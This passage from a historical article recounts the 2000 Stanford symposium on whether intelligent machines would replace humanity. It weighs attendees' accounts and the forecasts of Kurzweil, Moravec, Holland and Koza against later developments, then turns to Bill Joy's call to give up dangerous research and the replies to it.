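# The 2000 Stanford symposium "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?"

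## The event, its speakers and the surviving record

"Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" was a free public symposium at Stanford University on the afternoon of Saturday 1 April 2000. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised and moderated it. He invited eight people from computing, robotics, nanotechnology, journalism and astronomy to debate whether machines would overtake humans within the century and what would become of people if they did.

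The programme details come from an announcement that the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000) forwarded to a mailing list three days before the event, in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. The symposium ran from 1 pm to 5:30 pm in room 200 of the Teaching Center in Stanford's Science and Engineering Quad, with the last third open to the audience. Seven Stanford bodies sponsored it, including the departments of computer science and philosophy and a futurist club at the business school. The hall and an overflow room both filled. One attendee, who wrote up the day in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, put the crowd at 700 to 800.

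### The occasion

Two books from 1999 prompted the event. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for a reading machine for the blind and for electronic keyboards, wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Hans Moravec, a pioneer of mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. They independently forecast that computers would surpass people in the coming century. On 19 March, in *Re: ANNOUNCE: Kurzweil/Moravec Symposium*, Jones (2000) quoted an early notice that named the event after both men.

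By then Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had joined the argument with a long new essay in *Wired* on the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his alarm to the day in autumn 1998 when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference. He later showed friends a passage quoted in Kurzweil's book and watched their faces when they learned that it was by Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed people with parcel bombs in a campaign against technology (Wired, 2000). Joy came across Moravec's book at about the same time, so his essay was partly a response to the two authors he would now share a stage with. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a group that promotes nanotechnology, warned fellow members that things might "get a bit heated" and told them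 to expect a large press contingent.

The announcement shows how Hofstadter framed the question. It describes the two books as "not the works of crackpots", since the leading newspapers and magazines had reviewed them, often very favourably, but calls their scenarios "surrealistic, science-fiction-like, and often shocking". The good reviews are evidence that serious people had read the books, not that the forecasts were right, and the announcement doesn't claim that they were. Its questions include whether people will "pass the spiritual baton" to software minds, and whether their children or grandchildren will be the last to live an ordinary human life. It also explains the word "spiritual" in the title. A machine outstrips people "spiritually" when it has become deeply creative and deeply emotive.

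The announcement uses the terms "Moore's law" and "uploading". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It describes the industry's record and is not a law of nature. Uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer.

Some people thought the symposium was a hoax. The announcement invited readers to take the date "as you will", and when Callison-Burch's *Spiritual Robots Symposium* advertised the event on the technology site Slashdot, one commenter called it a not very elaborate April Fool's joke.

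### The choice of panel

Hofstadter wanted experts in each of the fields that Kurzweil and Moravec had drawn on, and he invited most of the speakers for that reason. John Holland, professor of computer science and psychology at the University of Michigan, had invented genetic algorithms, which breed solutions to a problem by varying a population of candidates and keeping the better ones. John Koza had invented genetic programming, which breeds whole computer programs in the same way. Both were well placed to judge whether machine intelligence could evolve without anyone designing it, though their field's record was mixed at the time. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, a paper from a volume in Holland's honour, conceded that genetic algorithms had so far played only a modest role in science and engineering.

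Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, spoke for molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom with molecule-sized machines, some of which could copy themselves. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* who wrote *Out of Control*, a book about machines that behave like living systems, took part as what he called a "social observer". Frank Drake, a radio astronomer, headed the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from other civilisations. The announcement gives no reason for including an astronomer. The most likely reason is the parallel that Kelly (2000), in *Spiritual Robots*, drew in the talk just before Drake's, where he argued that meeting an artificial intelligence would be the same kind of event as meeting an alien one.

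The announcement lists four primary speakers (Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and Holland) but further down mentions "three main speakers and five additional panelists". Callison-Burch's notice named only Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy. Probably Holland moved up from the panel late on and nobody corrected the text.

Hofstadter deliberately included no one on the panel who thought machine intelligence impossible. According to the attendee who wrote for the Integrity Papers, he told the audience that he had stacked the deck because he did not want an argument about whether a machine could be conscious. A second attendee, Ken Clements, took him to mean that he had left out the anti-technology movement, so that Joy had to represent that side alone. Linksvayer (2000) corrected Clements in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, a post to a mailing list, saying that the missing people were those who believe intelligence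 requires a biological brain, not those who think technology is bad. Linksvayer's version agrees with the first report and fits the panel better, since Joy feared intelligent machines but did not deny that they could exist.

The organiser chose panellists who believed machines could think, so their agreement on this is no evidence that it is true. The best-known sceptic left out was the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program can never amount to understanding anything. A week before the symposium, Slashdot's editors asked whether a more fundamental question should be settled first: "whether computers can achieve consciousness at all". The panel's disagreements are more informative. Holland and Koza accepted that machines could think but still doubted the timetable, so their doubts cannot be explained by a belief that only brains can think.

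Hofstadter had done something like this before. The Integrity Papers attender calls the Stanford afternoon the second in an "impromptu sequence" of gatherings but doesn't identify the first. The best candidate is the "Symposium on Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", held at Indiana University on 6 March 1999. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, it was a response to the books by Kurzweil and Moravec and to *When Things Start to Think*, by Neil Gershenfeld of the MIT Media Lab. A copy of Wikipedia's article on Hofstadter at Knowledge (XXG) credits him with organising such a symposium at Indiana that year, but the newspaper lists another organiser first, so Hofstadter may have shared the work.

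The other possibility is an older series at Stanford. In the autumn of 1997 Hofstadter ran public symposia there on whether computers were approaching human creativity. Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* announced the series, with sessions on chess and Go, language, humour and music. But there were five symposia, according to Indiana University's *Human vs Computer Creativity*, so "second" is a poor fit for the 2000 event. The series helps to explain the later event's backing, because the Center for Computer-Assisted Research in the Humanities, which hosted Hofstadter in 1997, was also a sponsor in 2000. Attendance in 1997 also helps to gauge the interest in 2000. Most of the 1997 sessions drew about 200 people, and only the one with the comedian Steve Martin reached 700.

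### What survives of the afternoon

Stanford had the event videotaped, and TechNetCast, the webcasting arm of the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, posted the recording in parts that June. On 21 June, Tripathi (2000) told a scholars' mailing list in *spiritual robots replace us?* that the talks by Kurzweil, Joy, Moravec, Holland and Kelly were online, and that those by Drake, Merkle and Koza would follow by the end of the month, along with the panel discussion. The rest apparently did appear, since the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* lists presentations by all nine participants.

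Much less is easy to find today. A saved copy of TechNetCast's page for Kelly's talk shows server errors where the video files should be. Archipress' *Algorithms & human thought* lists recordings of the talks by Hofstadter, Joy, Moravec and Merkle. Indiana University's archive has the 1997 symposia on video but not this one.

Transcripts of two talks survive. The TechNetCast page has Kelly's thirteen-minute talk, lightly edited, with the editor's additions in brackets. The other transcript, organism.earth's *will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, does not name its speaker, but he must be Moravec, because he answers Joy, defers to "Ray" on most points, and then sets out a plan for household robots that starts with a vacuum cleaner. The transcriber left out the audience, including several questions that Moravec breaks off to answer.

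Kelly later rewrote his talk as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, published in The Technium on his own website. The text keeps the talk's six-part plan but drops his closing "two-word answer", "no way", and adds a passage on instilling values in robots. Hofstadter wrote a paper on the subject soon after the symposium, *Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity*, which the blog post *Is the singularity near?* (2006) describes as setting out his philosophical reservations. Both texts are good evidence of the two men's views, but poor evidence of what they said on the day.

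The written record of the other speakers and the whole discussion consists of what people in the audience remembered. Most of it comes from three reports: Linksvayer's, from 4 April; one in the Integrity Papers, from 5 April; and a summary posted on Slashdot by a user called "csy". Readers can check the first two against the transcripts.

Linksvayer admits that he "zoned out" from thirst during Kelly's talk, but he recalls the calculator that beats everyone at arithmetic, the chart dotted with different minds, the comparison with extraterrestrials and the closing "no way", all of which appear in the transcript. He says that most of the discussion was "a blur" and that he was "fuzzy on the details" of Koza's argument, which is unfortunate because the argument depended on a number.

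The Integrity Papers report is livelier and less exact. Its author, who attended, recalls Moravec saying that computers now ran at 10 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, Moravec's measure of computing power) and would need 1,000 or more to match living things. In the transcript, Moravec says that robots already have 1,000 MIPS, roughly the brainpower of a guppy. Unless he contradicted himself later in the afternoon, the report is wrong on this point, and its other figures are suspect too.

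The two also disagree about the mood. Linksvayer did not find it "contentious at all", but the other attendee describes Joy and Merkle, seated shoulder to shoulder, clashing several times, and Kurzweil reading out a spoof press release in which Joy gave up software for good. Linksvayer, writing for the extropians, who hoped that technology would carry them beyond human limits, thought Joy a scaremonger, while the other attendee thought him a very sensible and cautious scientist. Their different sympathies make the points on which they agree more credible, including that Merkle never properly answered Joy.

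People's memories of what a speaker argued are better evidence than their memories of the exact words. Someone asked Joy whether software was keeping pace with Moore's law, and his reply got a big laugh. *Wired*'s news site quoted him as saying, "The size seems to be Moores Law. Its function is fixed," according to the copy in Broderick's *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* (2000). Davis (2000), in a reply with the same title, took the joke as a dig at Microsoft and paraphrased it as "A bigger pile of the same crap." Davis says Hofstadter asked the question, while csy says Holland did. In both versions of the reply, Joy's point is that programs were growing bigger without doing anything new, but neither version can be treated as his exact words.

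The Integrity Papers report has Holland speaking between Joy and Moravec, but Tripathi lists Moravec before Holland. Moravec's transcript supports Tripathi's order, because it opens with a retort to the previous speaker's "closing comments" and then turns to Joy's fears about terrorism. The order was therefore probably Hofstadter, Kurzweil, Joy, Moravec, Holland, Kelly, Drake, Merkle and Koza, which would also explain why TechNetCast labelled Kelly's talk "Part 6".

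Linksvayer counted two debates. The first was about speed. Kurzweil and Moravec expected faster computers to bring machines to human-level intelligence soon, and Holland and Koza did not. The second was about whether to give up research that might end in catastrophe. Joy urged this, with some support from Koza, while Merkle, Moravec and, less firmly, Kurzweil opposed it. Hofstadter had opened with a third question, which the Integrity Papers attendee recorded as "Who will be 'we' in '93?", meaning 2093, 2493 or the '93 of any later century. The phrase seems to be authentic, because Kelly tries to recall it in his transcript ("oh, who will be we?"). Hofstadter's question was whether the minds that inherit the world, whatever their bodies are made of, will be ones that people today could count as their own.

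## Would faster computers bring machine intelligence, and when?

Kurzweil and Moravec both argued that machines would think as well as people long before 2100. They reasoned that the computing power a fixed sum of money buys grows exponentially, so a cheap computer would match the processing power of a human brain within a few decades. They thought software that could use this power intelligently would arrive at about the same time, but they disagreed about where it would come from. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy it from the brain, while Moravec expected it to develop in robots that became a little more capable with each new product.

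Linksvayer mainly remembered Kurzweil talking at length about exponential and "double exponential" growth. Kurzweil's publications from those years are a better guide to his reasoning.

### Exponential growth

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous calculating machines from across the twentieth century. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called the growth "double exponential" because its rate was also increasing. Moore's law covers only the latest part of the curve, the period of integrated circuits. Kurzweil counted these as the fifth technology in the series, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and expected them to stop shrinking by 2019.

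Kurzweil thought computers would keep getting faster because of what he called the law of accelerating returns. He argued that each generation of tools helps people build the next, so improvement speeds up. When one kind of hardware nears its limit, demand for more speed leads people to develop a replacement. In a talk published by Edge, he named three-dimensional chips as the likely successor. John Searle, reviewing Kurzweil's book in The New York Review of Books, quoted his claim that the new technology would take over "without missing a beat".

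Edward Rothstein, a speaker at the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), found this the most startling part of Kurzweil's case, because it makes the rate of change independent of any particular invention. He added that it would change how people think about technology if someone could formalise it. It is far from certain that anyone could, because four shifts from one technology to another are a small sample, and a list of famous machines probably favours those that were fast for their price.

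Kurzweil was half right about what came next. Individual processors have gained speed slowly since about 2005, and most of the growth in computing power has come from chips that do thousands of calculations at once, mainly graphics processors. Growth outlasted the old method, as he predicted, but the new chips are still mostly flat silicon.

### The hardware sum

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and movement ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, which comes to 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so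 Moravec estimated its power at 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's guppy-level robots of 2000 ran at 1,000 MIPS. Matching a person would take 100,000 times as much computing power, or about 16.6 doublings. If power doubles every 12 months, as he believed it was doing in the late 1990s, robots would reach that level in about 2017. If it doubles every 18 months, his figure for the 1980s, they would reach it in 2025, and if every 24 months, as in Moore's law, in 2033.

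Kurzweil's figure for the brain was 200 times higher, at 20 million billion calculations a second. He gave it in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), where he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed around 2020. Starting from 1,000 MIPS, the higher figure moves the three dates to 2024, 2036 and 2048. Kurzweil could predict 2020 only because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

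Both estimates are shaky. Anders Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson commented on Moravec's paper in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat, specialised and highly optimised, so it may be a poor sample of the brain. He scaled up by number of neurons instead of volume, which makes the brain equivalent to only 1,000 to 10,000 retinas. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure was too small, but this correction lowers it to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. He also counted the signals passing between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, since evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one large one.

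These methods disagree by a factor of up to 10,000, but that is only about 13 doublings, or 13 years at one doubling a year. Moravec's estimates show how little such errors change the predicted date. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec says he started in the 1970s with a target of a trillion operations a second, then raised it to 10 trillion in the 1980s and later to 100 trillion. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach the target by 2020 or 2030. After raising the target to 100 trillion, he expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030.

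Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, does about 100 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second. That matches Moravec's estimate for the brain, five years earlier than he predicted but at twice the price. It is less than a hundredth of Kurzweil's estimate, five years after the date he predicted computers would reach it. The comparison is rough, because a graphics card is fast only at work that splits into many similar calculations. The card also has only about 32,000 megabytes of memory, far less than the roughly 100 million megabytes Moravec thought the brain held.

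Someone at the symposium asked whether intelligent software from a century later could run on the computers of 2000. Linksvayer recalled that Kurzweil and Moravec said no, because those computers lacked the storage and speed. He wondered why the software couldn't just run slowly. By Moravec's numbers, it would have needed about 28 hours for each second of thought and would not have fitted in memory.

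The main issue was the software, not when brain-level hardware would arrive. Kurzweil made a similar point in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he called the software more controversial than the hardware.

### Moravec's robots

According to the transcript, Moravec spent most of his talk on how the software would develop. In 1979 the Stanford Cart, a robot that steered by camera, took five hours to travel thirty metres across a cluttered room, mapping about thirty objects on the way. By 2000, with 1,000 MIPS, a robot could build a three-dimensional map of hundreds of thousands of points and update it about once a second.

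He wanted three-dimensional maps for a commercial reason. Research robots with two-dimensional maps got lost or stuck about once a day, and he expected robots with three-dimensional maps to run for months before that happened. Companies had tried to sell robot cleaners in the 1980s, but a specialist had to program the robots for every room, and it was cheaper to pay someone the minimum wage to push a cleaning machine.

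Moravec expected factory vehicles to use three-dimensional maps within five years. He also planned to have a robot vacuum cleaner before 2010. It would explore the house when first switched on, build a map, work out when nobody was home, and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. The owner would empty the dock about once a month. Larger machines with arms would follow, and perhaps by 2010 there would be a "universal robot" that could load programs for different chores, as a personal computer does. Three more generations would take thirty or forty years.

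Moravec had published a similar plan before. The table compares his *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) with his *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), an article that came eight months after the symposium.

| Generation | What it can do | MIPS, 1994 plan | MIPS, 2000 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Run programs for simple chores | 1,000 (reptile), 2000–2010 | 5,000 (lizard), perhaps by 2010 |
| Second | Learn from reward and punishment | 30,000 (mammal), 2010–2020 | 100,000 (mouse) |
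| Third | Rehearse actions in a simulated world, and imitate | 1 million (primate), 2020–2030 | 5 million (monkey) |
| Fourth | Reason abstractly | 30 million (human), 2030–2040 | 100 million (human) |

The power requirements rose between the two plans, but the first generation was still due by 2010. Moravec was not entirely consistent about when the process would end. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, at least ten years after the date he implied at Stanford.

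Moravec argued for this route on the grounds that it "demands no great theories or insights". Natural intelligence evolved in small steps, each producing an animal that could survive, and robots could develop the same way if each model earned enough to pay for the next. The weak point is the assumption that every step will yield a product people will buy. If a robot has to be much better than a vacuum cleaner before anyone wants it for other chores, vacuum cleaner sales may not bring in enough to fund the development in between.

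Moravec's forecast was roughly right about robot vacuum cleaners, but robots with arms took longer than he expected. iRobot's Roomba opened the mass market in 2002. It had no map and moved around the room until the floor was probably clean. Neato sold a model that made maps in 2010, and by 2018 a Roomba could remember a floor plan and empty itself into a dock. Roborock did not release a vacuum cleaner with an arm for picking up socks until 2025. That October, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot, and planned to have staff steer it remotely through chores it had not learned. General household robots were only starting to reach buyers in 2026, more than fifteen years after the date Moravec had predicted.

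Robots in factories and warehouses also developed differently than Moravec expected. He co-founded Seegrid, which by 2004 was building vehicles that navigated by sight. But when Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, much of the fleet still steered by markers on the floor, a method similar to those he thought had no future.

### Copying the brain

Kurzweil proposed scanning the brain, working out what each region does and writing programs that do the same. He argued in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the brain is several hundred specialised regions, which researchers can model one at a time. His best example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. Software based on these models could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier speech recognition programs could not do. Kurzweil thought thirty years was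 a conservative estimate for modelling all the regions in detail.

Kurzweil needed this plan because ordinary software improves too slowly. At the symposium he said that something like Moore's law applied to software too, and when Holland asked why, he mentioned only better development tools, according to Linksvayer. A year later, in Edge, he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while hardware's speed for the money doubled every year. Over thirty years, that makes programmers 32 times as productive and hardware a billion times faster for the money. By these figures, better tools would not let software keep up with hardware, and the brain would have to supply most of the design.

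So far it hasn't. Researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in October 2024. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has more than half a million times as many.

### Holland's objections

Holland doubted that the software would come on time. Linksvayer remembered him arguing that machine intelligence lacked a good enough theory, as did fusion power, which had therefore made little progress despite five decades of work and billions of dollars. The Integrity Papers attendee also thought Holland was waiting for the next big breakthrough, but said this impression came more from his manner than his words.

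Listeners recalled other objections, including that software had not kept pace with hardware. Another was that a genetic algorithm needs a fitness function, a score that decides which candidates survive, and nobody knew how to score intelligence. A third was that forecasts over many decades fail without strong theory. Holland also made this point in *The Next Fifty Years*, where he wrote that prediction is "fraught with hazard" when complex adaptive systems are involved.

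He also used the board game Go to show that some problems are too large for any computer. Published figures support this. John Tromp, a computer scientist, calculated that Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions and estimated that chess has about 5 × 10^44, so Go has roughly 10^125 times as many. A computer that could just manage to search all of chess would have to double in power more than 400 times to do the same for Go.

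Yet AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Its neural networks had learned, from human games and then from playing against itself, which moves were worth considering and who was winning, so it did not have to search all of Go. Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, as Searle noted in The New York Review of Books. According to AlphaGo's developers, their program examined thousands of times fewer positions in its first match against a professional than Deep Blue had. Holland was right that faster searching would not be enough. The program also had to learn judgement from examples, but that took a great deal of computing power. Go also has an obvious fitness function, since one player wins.

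Hanson had raised a similar objection two years before the symposium. Moravec's examples of progress that followed improvements in hardware (chess, vision, speech and handwriting) came from fields that many researchers avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and Hanson saw no reason why faster machines should help there. He also asked whether it would make sense to fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers if computing power drove progress. When Hanson pressed the point, Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but held that computer power was for the time being "the pacing factor for AI".

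A few days later Moravec worked through Hanson's idea with a simple model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20. If their employer fires all but ten and buys each of them a $10 million machine, they have enough computing power by year 14, but ten people cannot do enough trial and error to use it. Hanson replied that if the number of researchers made no difference to how efficiently they worked, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap. Moravec avoided this conclusion because he believed progress required trial and error, but this meant admitting that hardware alone does not set the pace.

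### Koza's brain second

As Linksvayer recalled, Koza had repeatedly used genetic programming to evolve programs that did some tiny part of what a human mind does, perhaps equal to one second of brain activity. He recalled Koza finding that the trial and error for each program took about 10^15 operations, an amount Koza called a "brain second". A 1,000-MIPS computer needs a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform that many. Linksvayer remembered "months on standard PCs", which fits a machine of a few hundred MIPS or less.

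A brain second would not be much of an obstacle if it only meant the computing power needed to keep up with a brain. The figure of 10^15 operations a second is ten times Moravec's estimate and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. Billy Brown, replying to Linksvayer on the mailing list, pointed out that a machine that fast was already under construction, and he expected AI researchers to get time on similarly powerful machines within about a decade.

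But Koza was measuring how much computation it takes to find a program, not to run one. According to Linksvayer, Kurzweil answered at the symposium that once a program has learned to do something, anyone can copy it. Moravec had already made the same point about speech recognition. Developers spend months or years training the software, but every customer gets a copy that is already trained.

Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 300 million brain seconds, which is about ten years of brain activity at Koza's rate. Producing each word or piece of a word takes only about 350 billion operations, so training took nearly a trillion times as much computation. Kurzweil was right that copying spreads the training computation over all the users, but Koza was also right that somebody has to do it first, along with the computation for all the attempts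 that fail. Only a few companies can now afford the largest training runs.

Koza's own method, genetic programming, did not lead to general intelligence, but it kept producing useful designs. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) counted at least 76 that were competitive with human work, including circuits, antennas and optical lenses. Genetic programming can test a change only by building and scoring the new candidate. Neural network training usually calculates which direction to change each adjustable number to reduce the error, so it wastes far fewer trials.

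### Learning without a theory

The systems of 2026 are built with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on very large numbers of examples. Its breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012, when a University of Toronto team won a major competition with a network trained on two consumer graphics cards. The core methods dated from the 1980s, and what had changed since then was mainly faster hardware and more data. This is the best evidence for Moravec's view that computing power determines the pace of progress.

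It also counts against Holland's comparison with fusion. Engineers have built very capable systems without a theory of intelligence, though they still cannot reliably predict what a larger network will be able to do. His doubt about fitness functions has held up better. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks where a computer can check the answer and on open-ended ones. One would expect this gap if progress depends on having a good score to train against.

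Moravec was wrong to expect abstract reasoning to come last, built on a robot's sense of the physical world. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Household robots were still learning to tidy up at the time.

Software has also improved much faster than even Kurzweil assumed. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If hardware performance per dollar doubled every year, it would account for only a twofold fall, so most of the gain must come from better models and better ways of running them. However, the estimate covers the cost of using existing abilities and is little evidence of what it costs to develop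 new ones.

Kurzweil's date could still prove right. He has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", a forecast quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). In 2000 that looked extreme, and Holland and Koza had good reasons to doubt it. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If Kurzweil turns out to be right about the date, it will be because training on examples worked so well, not because anyone copied the brain.

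## Should dangerous research be given up?

Joy believed the forecasts about computing power, and they frightened him. In his *Wired* essay, he expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought people would use them to design germs, molecular machines and robots that could copy themselves. He concluded that scientists should give up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and he called this "relinquishment".

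This position was new for Joy. In his October 1999 talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), he described the same dangers but asked only for a discussion of what people want to become.

### Joy's argument

Joy thought the new technologies would need only knowledge, which anyone can copy. He contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which require plutonium or enriched uranium and closely guarded information, and with the biological and chemical weapons programmes of the twentieth century, which tended to need large facilities. He called the new danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

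The products could also copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ can keep multiplying after its maker loses control of it. Joy's extreme case was "grey goo", a scenario from Eric Drexler, who popularised molecular nanotechnology. In it, tiny replicators spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), an interview published nine days after the symposium, Joy added that nobody could call such a thing back, and that the technologies were harder to contain because companies rather than armies were developing them.

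Linksvayer remembered Joy saying at Stanford that if even a few of the world's millions of dangerously disturbed people made a virulent germ in a basement, everyone was doomed. If a hundred million people had the means to do this and one in ten million of them wanted to, defenders would have to stop all ten attackers.

Joy therefore had to show that defence would fail. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere made of nanomachines, but Joy feared it would attack the biosphere as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that offence has the advantage because defence must be perfect, and no single measure can stop every virus.

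Linksvayer believed he heard Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50%. Joy's essay gives no estimate of his own but quotes two others. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30% or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which implies a risk below 50%. Joy probably quoted both at Stanford, which would explain the range Linksvayer remembered. Leslie's figure covered the next five centuries, but Joy's sentence about it leaves that out. In *How much do we need to know?* (Huang 2006), Joy said he did not expect extinction this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess".

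### What Joy wanted done

Joy modeled his proposal on arms control. The United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally, and treaties followed against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He wanted similar checks on laboratories and computer networks, and an oath for scientists like the Hippocratic oath, with whistleblowers to report those who broke it. Companies would have to open up secret work, so they would need new ways to protect their inventions. In Salon he suggested unpublished patents, but admitted that enforcing them sounded Kafkaesque.

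According to Linksvayer, Joy also mentioned strict corporate liability at Stanford, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless. Linksvayer complained that Joy gave hardly any detail about relinquishment, and Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, also found little that was practical. Joy later told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that the essay "wouldn't have been as striking" with a set of solutions. By then he had written a book manuscript that included prescriptions, but he was holding it back because they did not satisfy him.

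The biological weapons precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The 1972 treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. *Guiding Science* (Scheinin, 2001), a report on a San Francisco forum with Joy, mentions a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists made in 1990. The United States also gave up little by signing, because it kept its nuclear weapons, while the technologies that worried Joy promised cures and enormous profits.

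Shortly before the symposium, Joy told New York Times reporter Markoff (2000) that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development. He could at least control his own work. "I won't work on nanotechnology," he said in May, according to Jackson (2000) in *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages*.

Much of the argument at Stanford was over whether to ban dangerous research or allow it with safeguards. Joy's "relinquishment" is a ban, under which nobody does the work. A safeguard lets the work go ahead but limits what people can do with the results. A delay only postpones the work, to give defenders time to prepare.

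### Moravec on defence and competition

In the organism.earth transcript, Moravec compared the new technologies with dynamite. He said that books have spread the recipe everywhere and anybody can make a fertiliser bomb, yet attacks remain isolated and societies have found ways to counter them. He likened these countermeasures to the immune systems that bodies evolved once other organisms began to feed on them. He said an engineered disease might do "considerable damage", but the world would then put a thousand times as many people to work against it as had created it.

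The dynamite comparison misses Joy's point about copying, because people can spread the recipe for dynamite but an explosion doesn't copy itself. The immune system comparison is weak for a different reason. Immune systems evolved through the deaths of countless organisms that lacked good ones, whereas Joy feared a first attack so large that nobody would be left to learn from it.

Kurzweil made a better version of the argument in *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?*, at a later panel with Joy. He said that future weapons look unstoppable only when people imagine them used against today's unprepared world. He argued that defences would develop alongside them, and he did not accept that defence is necessarily weaker.

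The covid-19 pandemic was a fair test of how fast the world can mobilise. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, companies began designing vaccines within days, and mass vaccination started in December. Even so, the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. Moravec was right about both the mobilisation and the damage, but a virus designed to kill could do far more harm in the eleven months it took to begin mass vaccination.

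He also argued that the chance of stopping the research was "essentially zero". He took his main reason from Joy, who had said that people can do this work on a small scale without special materials. Competition would also keep the research going, because a company that makes a process slightly better grows at its rivals' expense. The two men agreed that the work was this accessible but drew opposite conclusions, since a ban is harder to enforce on a technology that is easier to misuse.

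Joy replied in Salon that societies limit competition all the time. Businesses would be more efficient if they did not have to pay for a social safety net, but most Western countries have chosen to have one. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid made a similar point against Joy in *The Invisible Future*. They wrote that even if he could see no brakes on technology, it did not follow that nobody could control it. Joy's own essay mentions one brake, the public's resistance to unlabelled genetically modified food. But a ban on dangerous knowledge has to hold everywhere, unlike a safety net, which works even if only one country has it.

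### Merkle's safeguard

Merkle wanted to find out first whether nanotechnology would help attackers or defenders more. If it favours defence, giving it up would make everyone less safe. According to an attendee's paraphrase in The Integrity Papers, he also warned that someone with another view of the world might do the research first if careful people did not.

Witnesses remembered Joy's response differently. The Integrity Papers attendee recalled him asking whether nanotechnology is "mainly offensive or defensive", and says that Merkle fudged the answer. In another recollection, Joy asked about biological weapons. That question would have been harder to dodge, because it was already clear that an attacker needs only one germ that works, while defenders need a remedy for every germ.

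Merkle's own proposal was the "broadcast architecture". According to Linksvayer, hardly anyone in the audience raised a hand when Merkle asked who had heard of it. Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote his 1992 description in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A large, ordinary computer works out how to build the product, then broadcasts a series of very simple instructions, such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left". Molecule-sized constructors receive each instruction and carry it out. Merkle called them "gutless wonders" because they can do little else.

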